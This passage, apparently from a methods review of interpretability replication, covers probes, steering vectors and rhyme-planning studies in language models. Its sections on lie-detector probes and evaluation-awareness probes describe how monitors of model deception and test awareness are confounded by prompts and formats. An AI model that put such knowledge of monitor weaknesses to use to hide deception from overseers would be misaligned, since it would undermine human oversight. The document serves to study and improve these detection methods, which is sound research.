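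They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of the malicious prompts but keep the phrasing, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes classified 63–92% of these harmless prompts as malicious. In a follow-up on two of the datasets, GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, and the probes then classified 83–100% correctly. The probes had mostly learned how people phrase the prompts in these collections. They often missed malicious prompts from other collections. One probe for Llama-3.1-8B caught only 29% of the prompts in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. A replication with fresh prompts from the original datasets would have confirmed the 98%.

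Better training data helps. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on XSTest, which pairs safe questions, such as how to kill a Python process, with harmful ones, such as how to kill a person. Alarming words appear in both classes, and the probes beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC in four models. On an independent set of prompts, the gain ranged from 0.03 to 0.20, and the probes flagged 29–42% of the prompts that only sounded harmful. A replication therefore also has to sample datasets, because a gain on one test set is weak evidence of a similar gain on another.

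How much a probe improves on word counts also depends on the property being predicted. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) found that word counts alone reach an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98 for toxicity and jailbreaks, but that a probe beats them by 13 points for sentiment. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), probes clearly outperformed word statistics. Kazei found both patterns in one small model, Qwen3-1.7B. Activations improved predictions of whether an answer would be correct by at most about 3 points, which is within the noise, but they improved predictions of whether the model would refuse or make something up by 7.4 points.

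### Lie detectors on new data

Leakage can come from the system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation) as well as from the question. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) rebuilt eight published probes for truth or deception and tested them on new data. They had models answer factual questions either as a helpful assistant or as a persona with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. In Llama 3.3 70B, most probes distinguished true answers from false ones with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.94.

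This looks like a successful replication. But every true answer followed the assistant prompt and every false answer followed a persona prompt, so a classifier that read only the system prompt would have scored 1.0. Measured against that baseline, the probes' gain was negative. von Klinski and colleagues then placed both answers after the same persona prompt:

| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same prompt |
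|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| The model's answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 |
| True and false answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 |
| Facts, plus instructions to answer wrongly (their own probe) | 0.980 | 0.976 |

The probe in the third row held up, and the system prompts in its training data didn't reveal the label. It still failed another test, in which the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer followed it. All but one of the earlier probes scored below chance on that test, so they had partly learned to detect whether an answer followed instructions. The new probe scored 1.0, as expected, because von Klinski and colleagues designed its training data to remove that confound. Its result on the personas is more impressive. They expect to find further confounds, and their Gemma 4 results support this. In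 that model, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three of their tests for specific confounds but only 0.171 when the answers shared a persona prompt.

Even transfer to several new datasets may not expose such a problem. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth worked on the others, but did poorly on sycophantic lies and on conversations where the user had asked the model to be dishonest. Transfer is informative only if the new data break a correlation that held in the old data.

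### Reliable and wrong

Psychologists distinguish a measurement's *reliability*, whether it gives the same result when repeated, from its *validity*, whether it measures what they think it does. A probe can be perfectly reliable and still measure something other than the property it is named after.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a game that shows this exactly. The prompt tells a model a secret bit, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With allies, the true bit and the answer that the game requires are always the same, so a probe trained on those trials could be tracking either. Testing it on a million more ally trials would not help. With rivals, the two are always opposite, so for any such probe

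AUROC for the truth + AUROC for the required answer = 1

In a Gemma-2-9B model that had learned to lie to rivals every time, a probe trained on ally trials scored 0.006 for the truth on rival trials. A probe trained on both kinds of trial recovered the truth perfectly, so the first probe's low score does not show that the model had hidden or lost it. However, the second probe may have been reading a copy of the prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B, two probes that were both 100% accurate on held-out ally trials scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival trials.

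A less artificial example comes from research on whether models can tell that they are being tested. Researchers often take the average activations on prompts that announce a test, subtract the average on ordinary prompts, and use the resulting direction as a probe. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, tried 36 pairs of wordings. Two directions built with the same wording from separate halves of the data had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, but with different wordings the similarity was 0.37. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between the probe's score and model size ranged from −0.99 to 0.94 depending on the wording. Extreme correlations are common with only four models, but Noël found that each wording's trend largely recurred on separate halves of the test items. Two published studies had disagreed about the sign of this correlation, and both could be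 accurate for the wordings they used.

A prompt's format can also make such probes misclassify it. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained a probe on benchmark questions and ordinary chat messages, then rewrote chat messages in the format of benchmark questions. The probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten messages as tests. A new probe, trained on both formats in both classes, made this mistake only 7.2% of the time. That doesn't prove the new probe detects testing, because it was evaluated on prompts from the same datasets it was trained on and may have learned to recognise the datasets.

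### Othello-GPT

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They trained probes to read from its activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares, compared with about 27% for the best linear probe on a random network. Probes with a hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7%. Li and colleagues concluded that if the model represented the board, the representation "does not have a simple linear form".

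Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, studied the same trained model. Linear probes for black, white and empty did badly again, with at most 75.0% accuracy. But when they labelled each disc as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player to move, the probes reached 99.6%.

A little algebra explains the difference. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. The disc's colour is then

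c = m × t

where 1 means black and −1 means white. A linear probe can add m and t but can't multiply them, so it can't recover the colour even if the activations contain both perfectly. A probe with a hidden layer can. About 53% of squares are empty, so a probe that always recognised empty squares and guessed the colour of the rest would be right about 53 + 47/2 = 76.5% of the time. That is close to the accuracy of the black-and-white linear probes in both studies.

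The second study reproduced both the poor result for black-and-white linear probes and the finding that the activations contain the board, so it would be wrong to call it a failed replication. It changed the conclusion about form. Li and colleagues had tested one way of labelling the squares and drew a conclusion about linear representations in general. The second study corrected that overly broad null and added a new claim, the mine-and-yours representation. An equivalence test would not have revealed the error, because more games would only have given a more precise estimate of the same low accuracy. Nanda and colleagues write that they don't contradict the first study, which is true of its measurements but less true of its remark on linear form.

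The case also shows that a "suitable" baseline has to be limited in what it can compute. A short program that knows the rules can work out the whole board from the moves, so an unrestricted text-only baseline could reach 100% and no probe could beat it. The probe should test whether the model has made the board easy to read, so the right comparison is a linear classifier on the moves themselves or on a random network's activations.

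Because both teams used the same weights, the second study could not show whether other models do this. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, applied an unsupervised method to seven language models trained on Othello and recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy. That supports the claim that such models learn the board, but it does not directly test whether they represent it linearly.

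### Does the model use it?

Both Othello studies tested whether the model uses the board information that the probes decode. They changed the activations so that the probe's output would show one disc flipped, then checked whether the model's predicted moves were legal on the altered board. Without the change, the predictions contained 2.7 errors on average. The first team reduced this to 0.12 by adjusting the activations step by step, and Nanda and colleagues reduced it to 0.10 by simply adding a vector. Two interventions based on different probes therefore support the same causal claim about one model. The model may also have another way to find legal moves, because late in the game it often computed the right moves at an earlier layer than the one where the probes could decode the complete board.

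A successful intervention doesn't show that a direction is the only one, or that it has the meaning its name suggests. Kazei used different methods to find three directions in Qwen3-1.7B, 50° to 81° apart. Pushing the activations along any of them made the model start most of its wrong answers with the opening words of a refusal. Only about a third of these became real refusals. Forcing the model to begin with the same words, without touching its activations, produced real refusals equally often. The directions seem to control how the reply starts, and a replication that measured only the first word would have missed this.

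Directions can also change while decodability stays nearly the same. Tsatsos found that the direction separating harmful from harmless prompts rotated by 17° to 35° when developers turned base models into chat or reasoning models. Without retraining, the old probe's AUROC on XSTest changed by less than 0.03. Similarity between directions is therefore the wrong test of whether a property is still decodable.

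| Claim | What to compare | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The property is decodable | Gain over the same baseline, on data that break the likely shortcuts | A gain below the agreed minimum, where the baseline leaves room for more |
| It has a particular form | This form against rivals, such as nonlinear probes and other labels | A rival that does clearly better |
| The model uses it | Complete behaviour after an intervention, compared with random changes of equal size | No larger effect than the random changes have |

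The second team also has to decide whether to reuse the original probe or train a new one. Training a new probe tests whether the property can still be decoded, while reusing the original tests whether the same direction still works. Jayabahu tried both on 14 variants of a system prompt for one model. Newly trained probes scored from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials, as though some prompts had reversed the model's representation of the truth. Most of that apparent change came from retraining the probe, since the original never scored below 0.875.

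## Steering claims: average effects, individual inputs and chosen strengths

A probe only reads the activations, while a steering vector changes them. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, describes a common way to build one. One of the target behaviours is short-sightedness, and a typical question offers the model 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week, as options A and B. Braun ran each question through Llama 2 7B Chat twice, once with the short-sighted answer already filled in and once with the patient one, and recorded layer 13's activations at the answer. The vector is the average difference over N questions:

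s = (1/N) × Σ (activations with the short-sighted answer − activations with the patient answer)

Braun used 250 questions. To steer the model on a new question, one adds λs to layer 13's activations, where s is the steering vector and λ is the strength. The measure of the behaviour is the logit of the short-sighted answer minus the logit of the patient one, and the effect of steering is the change in that difference.

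People draw three claims from experiments like this. The *vector claim* is that this vector changes this model at a given layer and strength. The *recipe claim* is that vectors built this way work in language models generally. The *representation claim* is that the direction is how the model represents the concept, so that s stands for short-sightedness rather than something that happens to accompany it. A second team can test the vector claim by trying new questions on the same model. It has to build new vectors in other models to test the recipe claim, because one model's activations don't correspond to another's. Passing these tests, however many times, would not settle the representation claim.

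### A scoring error, and nine more models

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested the recipe claim for three methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The original studies covered only a few models.

One of the methods, DoLa, doesn't add a vector. It compares the probabilities q that the final layer gives to each possible next word with those that researchers can read out from an earlier layer, and scores each word by

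F(word) = log q_final(word) − log q_early(word)

DoLa is based on the idea that factual knowledge enters in the later layers, so a word whose probability rises late is more likely to be true. A setting called α excludes words that the final layer makes improbable. The DoLa paper tested only Llama 1 models. It reported that the method raised Llama 7B's MC2 from 0.41 to 0.64 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt models to repeat popular falsehoods. MC2 is the share of probability that the model gives to the true answers among those on offer.

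To score an answer of several words, one normally adds up the words' log-probabilities. The DoLa team added up the values of F without first converting them into log-probabilities. Log-probabilities are negative, so each extra word lowers an answer's score. The values of F were all positive, so each extra word raised it, which helped whenever a true answer was the longest. Da Silva and colleagues corrected this, and also applied the faulty scoring to the unsteered model after shifting its logits to make them positive:

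| Llama 7B on TruthfulQA | MC2 |
|---|---|
| No steering | 0.41 |
| No steering, faulty scoring | 0.62 |
| DoLa, as first reported | 0.64 |
| DoLa, correct scoring, original α of 0.1 | 0.44 |
| DoLa, correct scoring, retuned α of 0 | 0.52 |

Nearly all of the reported gain appears without steering. The corrected gain is 11 points instead of 23, and only about 4 points at the original α.

They then tried DoLa on nine other models, searching first over four ranges of early layers and then over six values of α. MC2 changed by at most one point in six models and fell by 7 and 17 points in two Qwen models. In the ninth, Pythia 6.9B, it rose by 15 points, but DoLa lowered that model's score on FACTOR, a second test of factual accuracy, from 51% to 48%.

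The summary "DoLa failed to replicate" would merge two different results. The first uses the same model and questions as the original, so it is a reproduction with one correction (SCORE would call it a robustness test), and it found a smaller effect. On FACTOR, DoLa raised Llama 7B's accuracy from 58% to 63%, slightly more than the DoLa team had reported. The second is a replication of the recipe claim in new models, where the effect was mostly absent. A plain rerun would not have revealed the scoring error, since Da Silva and colleagues got 0.62 with the faulty scoring, close to the published 0.64.

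The lack of gains elsewhere depends partly on how they chose the settings. They chose the ones with the best MC1, the share of questions on which the model prefers the one correct answer. If they had chosen by MC2, MC2 would have risen by 11 points in OLMo 7B, 8 in Llama 2 7B and 5 in Mistral 7B, although MC1 falls at those settings. A second team therefore needs to name the measure it will use to choose settings before it starts searching.

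### Function vectors and task vectors

The other two methods compress examples of a task, such as giving a word's antonym or a country's capital, into a vector. A function vector, which Todd and colleagues introduced, is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads. A task vector is a layer's whole activation from a prompt with examples, and researchers copy it into a prompt without examples. Da Silva and colleagues tried 11 tasks and expressed the model's accuracy under steering as a share of its accuracy with five examples in the prompt.

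| Share of model-task pairs that recover | Over 50% | Over 90% | Over 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, after a search | 76% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors | 69% | 35% | 16% |

All three rows use the best layer for each pair. The search also covered eight head counts and eight strengths, for a total of 2,048 combinations in a model with 32 layers. Da Silva and colleagues chose the best combination using the same 50 test words on which they report accuracy. If the true accuracy were 40% at every setting and the errors were independent, the best of 2,048 would score about 64%. The real inflation is smaller because every setting is tested on the same words, so the errors aren't independent. Selecting the best setting this way still favours steering, which makes the failures more convincing and the successes less so.

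The models also differed in how many heads the vector needed, which matters because the theory behind function vectors holds that a few heads carry the task. In GPT-J, a model from the original study, two of the 448 heads were nearly enough for the capitals task. In Mistral 7B, the vector had no effect until it included 128 of 1,024 heads. Da Silva and colleagues found no clear link between these differences and the models' size, architecture or training.

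Which behaviours are easy to steer seems to carry over better between models. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) built vectors for 40 datasets in a Llama and a Qwen model, and the effects had a rank correlation of 0.77 between the two. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) measured how directly a concept's representation in Gemma feeds into the output. This measure predicted the effect of steering in a Qwen and a Llama model, with rank correlations of 0.85 and 0.88. So a claim about which behaviours are steerable may replicate even if a claim about the size of the effect does not.

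### Inputs that move the wrong way

Most work before 2024 reported only the average effect of steering. Tan and colleagues measured the effect on each input and found several datasets in which the vector pushed almost half of the inputs away from the intended behaviour. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built vectors from seven types of prompt for 36 datasets. The average effect was positive for every prompt type, but about a third of the inputs moved the wrong way. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

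An average easily hides this. If effects are normally distributed across inputs, a third of them are negative when the average is 0.43 standard deviations above zero. With the 500 test questions that Braun and colleagues used, such an average has z = 0.43 × √500 = 9.6. Here are two invented studies of 500 questions each:

| | Original | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in logit difference | 1.0 | 1.0 |
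| Standard deviation between inputs | 0.6 | 2.3 |
| z of the average | 37 | 9.7 |
| Inputs moved as intended | 95% | 67% |

The replication succeeds by every criterion that compares averages. But someone using the vector to prevent a behaviour would encourage it in a third of cases, when the original study had led them to expect a twentieth. Replication teams should compare the share of inputs that move in the intended direction as well as the average. This comparison takes no extra runs, and with 500 questions the standard error of the share is only about 2 percentage points.

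The share of inputs that move in the intended direction counts a tiny shift the same as a large one, and even a meaningless vector will move about half of the inputs that way. Teams can count only shifts above a minimum size and compute the same share for random vectors. They should also plot the whole distribution, because it may have more than one peak. Tan and colleagues found datasets with two clusters of inputs, one of which sometimes moved the wrong way. This happened partly because some vectors worked better when the target answer was labelled B than when it was labelled A, or the reverse, although the team had balanced the labels when building the vectors. A second study with the same balance would get the same average and miss the problem unless it reported results for the two labels separately.

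It may be possible to predict which vectors will be unreliable. Braun found that steering worked on more inputs when the individual differences that make up the average pointed in similar directions, and when the two sets of activations overlapped less along the vector. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, also report a strong link between separation and steerability. But Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found essentially none across 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B (r = −0.05). The disagreement could be because they measured the size of the average difference, while Braun's index also accounts for the spread around each average. If the link holds up, original teams could state in advance how much separation a vector needs.

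### Original settings or new ones?

Steering a model requires choosing a layer and a strength. A team replicating a result can keep the original values or search for its own, and there are good arguments for both.

Keeping the original layer and strength prevents the team from searching until something works. This is clearly right for the vector claim, which is about one vector at one layer and strength, so only the prompts should change. It is less clear what keeping them would mean in another model. Layer 13 of 32 has no exact counterpart in a model with 40 layers, and the same strength may have a much stronger effect. Tan and colleagues found that layer 13 worked best in their Llama model and layer 21 in their Qwen model, so a failure at layer 13 in Qwen would have been weak evidence against the recipe.

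Retuning tests whether the recipe works when somebody applies it competently, which is usually what the original authors meant. The search raised the share of model-task pairs in which function vectors reached the 90% level from 20% to 52%. But a search will also find settings that work by luck, so the team has to choose them on one set of prompts and report results on another. Tan and colleagues used 40% of each dataset to build the vector, 10% to choose the layer and 50% for the test. In *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, Xu and Sun (2026) found that three of their steering set-ups met their standard for usefulness on the four moral dilemmas they used for development, but none met it on eight new dilemmas. Random vectors used for comparison should get the same search, or the best of many real attempts will be compared with a single random one.

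In a new model, the team can do both, starting with the original settings (translated to the same relative depth and relative strength):

| Original settings | Retuned, on new prompts | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Work | The recipe and its settings carry over |
| Fail | Work | The recipe carries over, but needs tuning for each model |
| Fail | Fail | The recipe doesn't work in this model |
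| Work | Fail | One of the results is probably chance, or the search overfitted |

Under the third reading, the result of a replication depends on which layers and strengths the second team tries. If the original paper doesn't say which to try, the original team can always reply that the second team should have tried more. The search procedure is part of the method, so the paper should specify it as exactly as the formula for the vector.

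### Damage, and a plain instruction

Strong enough steering will change almost any model's behavior, but it may also make the model's answers incoherent. Bas and Novak varied the strength from 1 to 20 and had GPT-4.1 score the answers. As strength increased, the target trait first became stronger and then weaker, while coherence and relevance fell steadily. Steered answers averaged 49 out of 100 for coherence, compared with about 88 when the researchers told the model how to behave instead. These averages cover all trials, apparently including strengths that nobody would choose in practice, so a vector with a tuned strength should do less damage. The multiple-choice tests of Tan and of Braun can't detect this damage because they use only the scores of two possible answers.

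If the original vector shifted the score by 20 points and left the answers intact, a replication that matches the shift only by making half of the answers incoherent has not found the same effect. The criterion for replication should therefore limit side effects, and the limit should be set in advance. Xu and Sun's standard for usefulness, which uses scales from 0 to 1, requires steering to raise the target score by at least 1/12 and beat random vectors by at least 1/24. Steering may lower coherence and factual fidelity by no more than 0.05 on average, and may lower them in no more than a tenth of answers. A second team should check such limits with a non-inferiority test.

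Prompting is the obvious alternative to steering, and the comparison depends on the behaviour. These are Bas and Novak's average trait scores for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Target | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona types, such as pirates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

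If a paper recommends steering as a method of control, then a replication in which a one-line instruction works better and does less damage counts against that recommendation, even if the vector has exactly the effect the paper reported. If the paper makes only a causal claim, prompting can instead serve as a check on the experiment. When neither the vector nor an instruction changes the behaviour, the model may be incapable of the change, or the measure may not detect it, so the failure is only weak evidence against the steering claim.

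### Does the vector carry the concept?

Xu and Sun designed a test of the representation claim. They built one vector for Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and one for utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces. An AI judge scored each answer to a moral dilemma for its use of both theories. For each theory they computed

specificity = score with that theory's vector − score with the rival theory's vector

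and averaged the two results. In three models, an equivalence test put this average below 1/12 for every type of vector and every positive strength in the main experiment. Written instructions for the two theories scored between 0.75 and 1 on the same measure. The two vectors often produced the same answer word for word. They mostly shared a general request to apply some ethical theory, and the part that distinguished them made up only 5–8% of their squared length.

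Vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone passed the test in all three models at twice their natural length, so the test can detect a specific effect. The ethics result also held on 24 further dilemmas. The main experiment used fairly weak steering, at most half of the vectors' natural length, which makes a small difference less surprising, but the ethics vectors reached the margin in only one model at full and twice natural length. A second AI judge agreed only weakly with the first on the Kantian scores, and this weakness is harder to dismiss.

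A comparison with random vectors would not have revealed the problem, because random vectors don't contain the general request either. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) found a similar case, in which a vector had a specific effect that didn't fully match its intended meaning. In a Llama model, a task's function vector had a normalized effect of 0.82, while four other directions of equal length had effects between −0.32 and 0.09. The researchers then changed which label stood for which answer without changing the task. The unsteered models followed the new labels, but the steering effect did not reverse. Part of it stayed with the same literal label, so the vector was at least partly promoting a word rather than the correct answer.

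A steering vector with the right meaning may not be the only one that works. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, note that if some direction v₀ has no effect on the later layers, then v and v + v₀ produce the same behaviour, so behaviour can't show which of them is the model's own representation. Their argument is sound for small pushes, but their experiments support it less well than they suggest. In Qwen2.5-3B, adding a perpendicular vector of equal length to the steering vector changed the logits 0.67 to 0.73 times as much as replacing the steering vector with a random one. Geometry alone predicts a ratio of about 1/√2, or 0.71, because two perpendicular vectors of length 1 are √2 apart. The added vector also changed the logits roughly as much as steering itself did, so it did affect the later layers. In Llama the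 ratio was lower, between 0.47 and 0.68, which fits their argument better. The results of Braun and colleagues are more persuasive. Their vectors, built from the same questions with different prompts, had cosine similarities as low as 0.07 but performed about equally well on average.

### Criteria for a vector, a recipe and a representation

The vector claim is the easiest to judge. The second team keeps the model, vector, layer and strength, and uses new prompts. It should find an average effect within an agreed margin of the original, a similar share of inputs moved as intended, and no more damage than the original reported. Prompts are easy to produce in large numbers, so the team can check all three results with equivalence or non-inferiority tests.

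For the recipe claim, the sample is a set of models. In each model, the second team tunes the vector on some prompts and tests it on others. The recipe succeeds if the vector beats equally tuned random vectors by a minimum amount without exceeding the limits on damage. The team then reports the share of models in which the recipe works and the spread of effects. Da Silva and colleagues' 52% is useful to somebody deciding whether to try function vectors in a new model, though it means little as a pass or fail. If the original paper covered several behaviours, the team can also check whether the behaviours keep the same rank order.

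To replicate the claim that a vector represents a concept, a team needs more than the same steering effect on more prompts or models. It needs a test whose result would differ if the vector carried something else, such as a comparison with a rival concept's vector or a change of labels. Passing such a test gives some support for naming the direction after the concept. Calling it *the* model's representation of the concept would also require showing that quite different directions don't have the same effect, and the vectors from different prompts suggest that they often do.

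## One finding under every criterion: do language models plan rhymes?

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku plans the second line of a rhyming couplet, picking the rhyme first and writing towards it. A model could instead improvise, choosing words one at a time and looking for a rhyme only at the end of the line. Several teams have since looked for planning in other models, so this finding is a good one for trying out the criteria.

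Claude followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues studied this using a *cross-layer transcoder*, a second network that imitates part of the model's computation with millions of features, few of which are active at once. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the line break, before the model began the second line. The researchers suppressed these features and injected one for "green", at one position in the text at a time. This affected the last word only at the line break. Suppressing "rabbit" also changed the words leading up to the rhyme.

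They then injected "rabbit" and "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. But they found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that the transcoder may have missed some features, or that the model may not always plan.

### Three claims in one result

In September 2026, Éric Jacopin tested this on four small open models. *Planning or Improvisation?* splits the finding into three claims:

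1. The intervention works at only one position.
2. That position is the line break before the line.
3. Features for the planned word are active there before the model writes the line.

The first claim is compatible with improvisation. If the one effective position is immediately before the rhyme, the intervention may just make the model output the injected word next. The evidence for planning comes from the other two claims.

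Jacopin's earlier paper shows why the split is needed. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) steered two small models, found one position in each where steering worked, and described these results and Anthropic's as "the same pattern". But in the small models that position was the last token before the rhyme, where steering had no effect in Claude. The result would count as a successful replication if we compared only the shape of the two graphs, flat with a single spike, but as a contradiction if we compared the location of the spike.

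A second team can split other findings in the same way, then ask what else could have produced each part and what result would count against that part but not the others.

### One position, but the wrong one

Jacopin's models had 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, and the open transcoders for them had far fewer features than Anthropic's. The studies differed more in how they found features. Lindsey and colleagues started from a finished line and traced which active features had contributed to its last word. The tools for this were not available for the open transcoders, so Jacopin searched for features whose output makes a particular word more likely. That search finds features that make a model output "rabbit" immediately, but it could miss features that represent a rabbit before the model reaches the word.

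The experiment covered seven settings, each combining a model, a transcoder and a rhyme. The prompts were four-line poems that stopped just before the final rhyme. In every setting, steering raised the probability of the injected word at only one position, which was the last token in six settings and the one before it in the seventh. If all positions had been equally likely, the chance of all seven falling within the last two tokens would be about 3 in 100 million. Of 444 further combinations of prompt and injected feature, 247 had a detectable effect, always at the last token. The first claim therefore replicates by the significance criterion.

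This test is easy to pass, though, because it assumes that all positions are equally likely. When Jacopin injected random features in three of the settings, 25 of the 30 also had their largest effect at the last token, each on the word it promotes most. An injection at the last token acts directly on the next word, while an earlier one can affect that word only through attention. So the single spike mostly shows where steering works best, whichever feature is injected.

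The size of the effect does distinguish rhyme features from random ones, at least in some settings:

| Setting | Probability of the injected word, steered | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.48 | 10 million times |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.85 | 800,000 times |
| Qwen3-0.6B, one transcoder | 0.009 | 34,000 times |
| Qwen3-0.6B and 1.7B, four other settings | Below 0.000005 | 4 to 157 times |

No random feature raised the probability of its own top word above 0.003. The first two settings are far above that, and in both the steering would visibly change the text. In the third, steering made the word 34,000 times more likely, but its probability was still under 1%. That increase also depended heavily on which feature was used, since another feature for the same rhyme gave only a 3.5-fold increase. By effect size, then, the first claim passes in two of the seven settings. Nobody can compute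 a ratio to the original effect, because Lindsey and colleagues report neither a steering strength nor a baseline probability for that experiment.

The second and third claims did not replicate by any criterion. Steering at a line break never noticeably changed the injected word's probability. Features that point to the upcoming rhyme were no more common at line breaks than in the middle of lines.

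### A measure that the injected word can satisfy

These prompts left the model only one word to write, so it had nothing to plan. Jacopin therefore cut the poems off at the last line break, steered at that point, and let the models write the whole fourth line. In Gemma 2 2B, the injected word, "around", became the *first* word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples. A typical result was "Around the town, she went about." Steering strongly affected the next word, but the line still ended in the poem's original rhyme.

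Jacopin had decided in advance to count a line as redirected if its last word belonged to the injected word's rhyme group, such as "found" or "around" itself. By that measure, steering raised the number of redirected lines from 21 to 38, which is significant at the usual threshold. But a line that opens with "Around" and later repeats it also counts, although repeating a word is no sign of a plan. Jacopin recounted under stricter rules:

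| Last word is in the injected rhyme group, and | Unsteered | Steered | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further condition | 21 of 720 | 38 of 720 | 0.03 |
| The last word is not "around" | 17 of 720 | 23 of 720 | 0.42 |
| "Around" appears nowhere in the line | 17 of 720 | 0 of 720 | 0.00001 |

The increase disappears under the second rule and becomes a highly significant decrease under the third. Jacopin concludes that steering removes redirected lines that the model would have produced on its own.

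That last step goes too far, because steering put "around" into 703 of the 720 lines, leaving only 17 that could have passed the third rule. Without steering, 715 lines could have passed and 17 did, a rate of 2.4%. At that rate, 17 lines would produce 0.4 successes on average, so finding none isn't evidence of a decrease. The second rule gives the fairest comparison of the three, and it shows no detectable change.

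A replication team could make either mistake with any steering vector that promotes a word. If the vector can satisfy the success measure just by inserting that word, the team will find effects that aren't there. If it then discards every output containing the word, it may discard nearly all of the steered outputs and few of the others. It should at least report how many outputs remain in each group.

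The original 70% also counts lines that end in the injected word. Simple insertion is a less likely explanation there, because the word came at the end of a sensible line, several words after the intervention. It would still help to know how often "green" or "rabbit" appeared elsewhere in the line. The scoring rule also isn't entirely clear, since one of the "rabbit" successes that Lindsey and colleagues list ends in "hare".

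### Small telescopes on real data

Jacopin's last experiment doesn't use transcoders. It uses pairs of poems that differ only in the last word of the third line, which sets the rhyme for the fourth. Jacopin copied the activations at the line break, in every layer, from one poem into the other and let Gemma 2 2B write the fourth line. If the model stored a planned rhyme at the line break, the new line should often have taken the other poem's rhyme. This happened in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 of 1,260 when no activations were copied (p = 0.12).

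The small-telescopes criterion asks whether this rate is too low for the original study to have detected. The original effect is a proportion, so an exact calculation is better than the formula with standard errors:

1. Take 4 in 1,260, or 0.3%, as the rate at which lines land on the target by chance.
2. With 25 poems, one success would not be significant, because the probability of at least one by chance is 7.6%. Two would be, at 0.3%.
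3. Find the true rate r at which 25 poems give two or more successes a third of the time:

1 − (1 − r)²⁵ − 25r(1 − r)²⁴ = 0.33

This gives a threshold of r = 4.7%. At that rate, we would expect 59 redirected lines in 1,260. Jacopin found 11, so the replication counts as a failure. If the original study injected both words in all 25 poems, it made 50 attempts, and the threshold falls to 2.4%, or 30 lines, which is still significantly more than 11.

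This calculation is only an illustration, because the experiments used different methods and models. Lindsey and colleagues injected a feature for one word and counted lines that ended in it, while Jacopin replaced the whole activation and counted any word with the right rhyme. The models also differ in skill. Gemma 2 2B kept to the poem's own rhyme in only 28% of the unpatched lines, so even a perfect transfer of the plan could hardly have reached 70%.

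The 1,260 lines also come from only seven pairs of poems, 180 from each. If all 11 redirected lines came from one pair, that pair would have a rate of 6% and the others zero. Treating the pairs as the sample would then give an upper 95% limit of roughly 2.6% for the average rate, so the replication would still fail against the bar of 4.7% but not against the bar of 2.4%.

The verdict also depends too much on the assumed chance rate. Claude probably ends far fewer than 0.3% of its lines in "green" or "rabbit" without intervention. If the true figure were one in 2,000, a single success would have been significant and the bar for 50 attempts would be 0.8%, so Jacopin's 0.9% would no longer count as a failure. This bar doesn't tell us much, because the original effect was so large that a few poems could have been enough to detect even a tiny fraction of it. A minimum chosen for its relevance,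 say that patching should redirect at least a tenth of the lines, gives a more stable verdict. Jacopin's result is clearly below that minimum, even with the pairs as the sample.

The replication also clearly fails the prediction interval criterion if one ignores differences between models. The standard deviation between models would have to be about 25 percentage points for 70% and 0.9% to be compatible. That much variation is plausible, since a test of 14 open models found a gap almost as large as the one between 70% and 0.9%.

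### Larger models and other tools

In May, before Jacopin's study, Ma and Rui (2026) published *Where's the Plan?*, which tests the line break on the largest open models. They patched activations between poems with different rhymes in 14 models from three families, with up to 70 billion parameters. Patching the last word of the first line redirected the rhyme in most of the models. Patching the line break redirected 67% of lines in Gemma 3 27B and at most 7% in each of the other 13.

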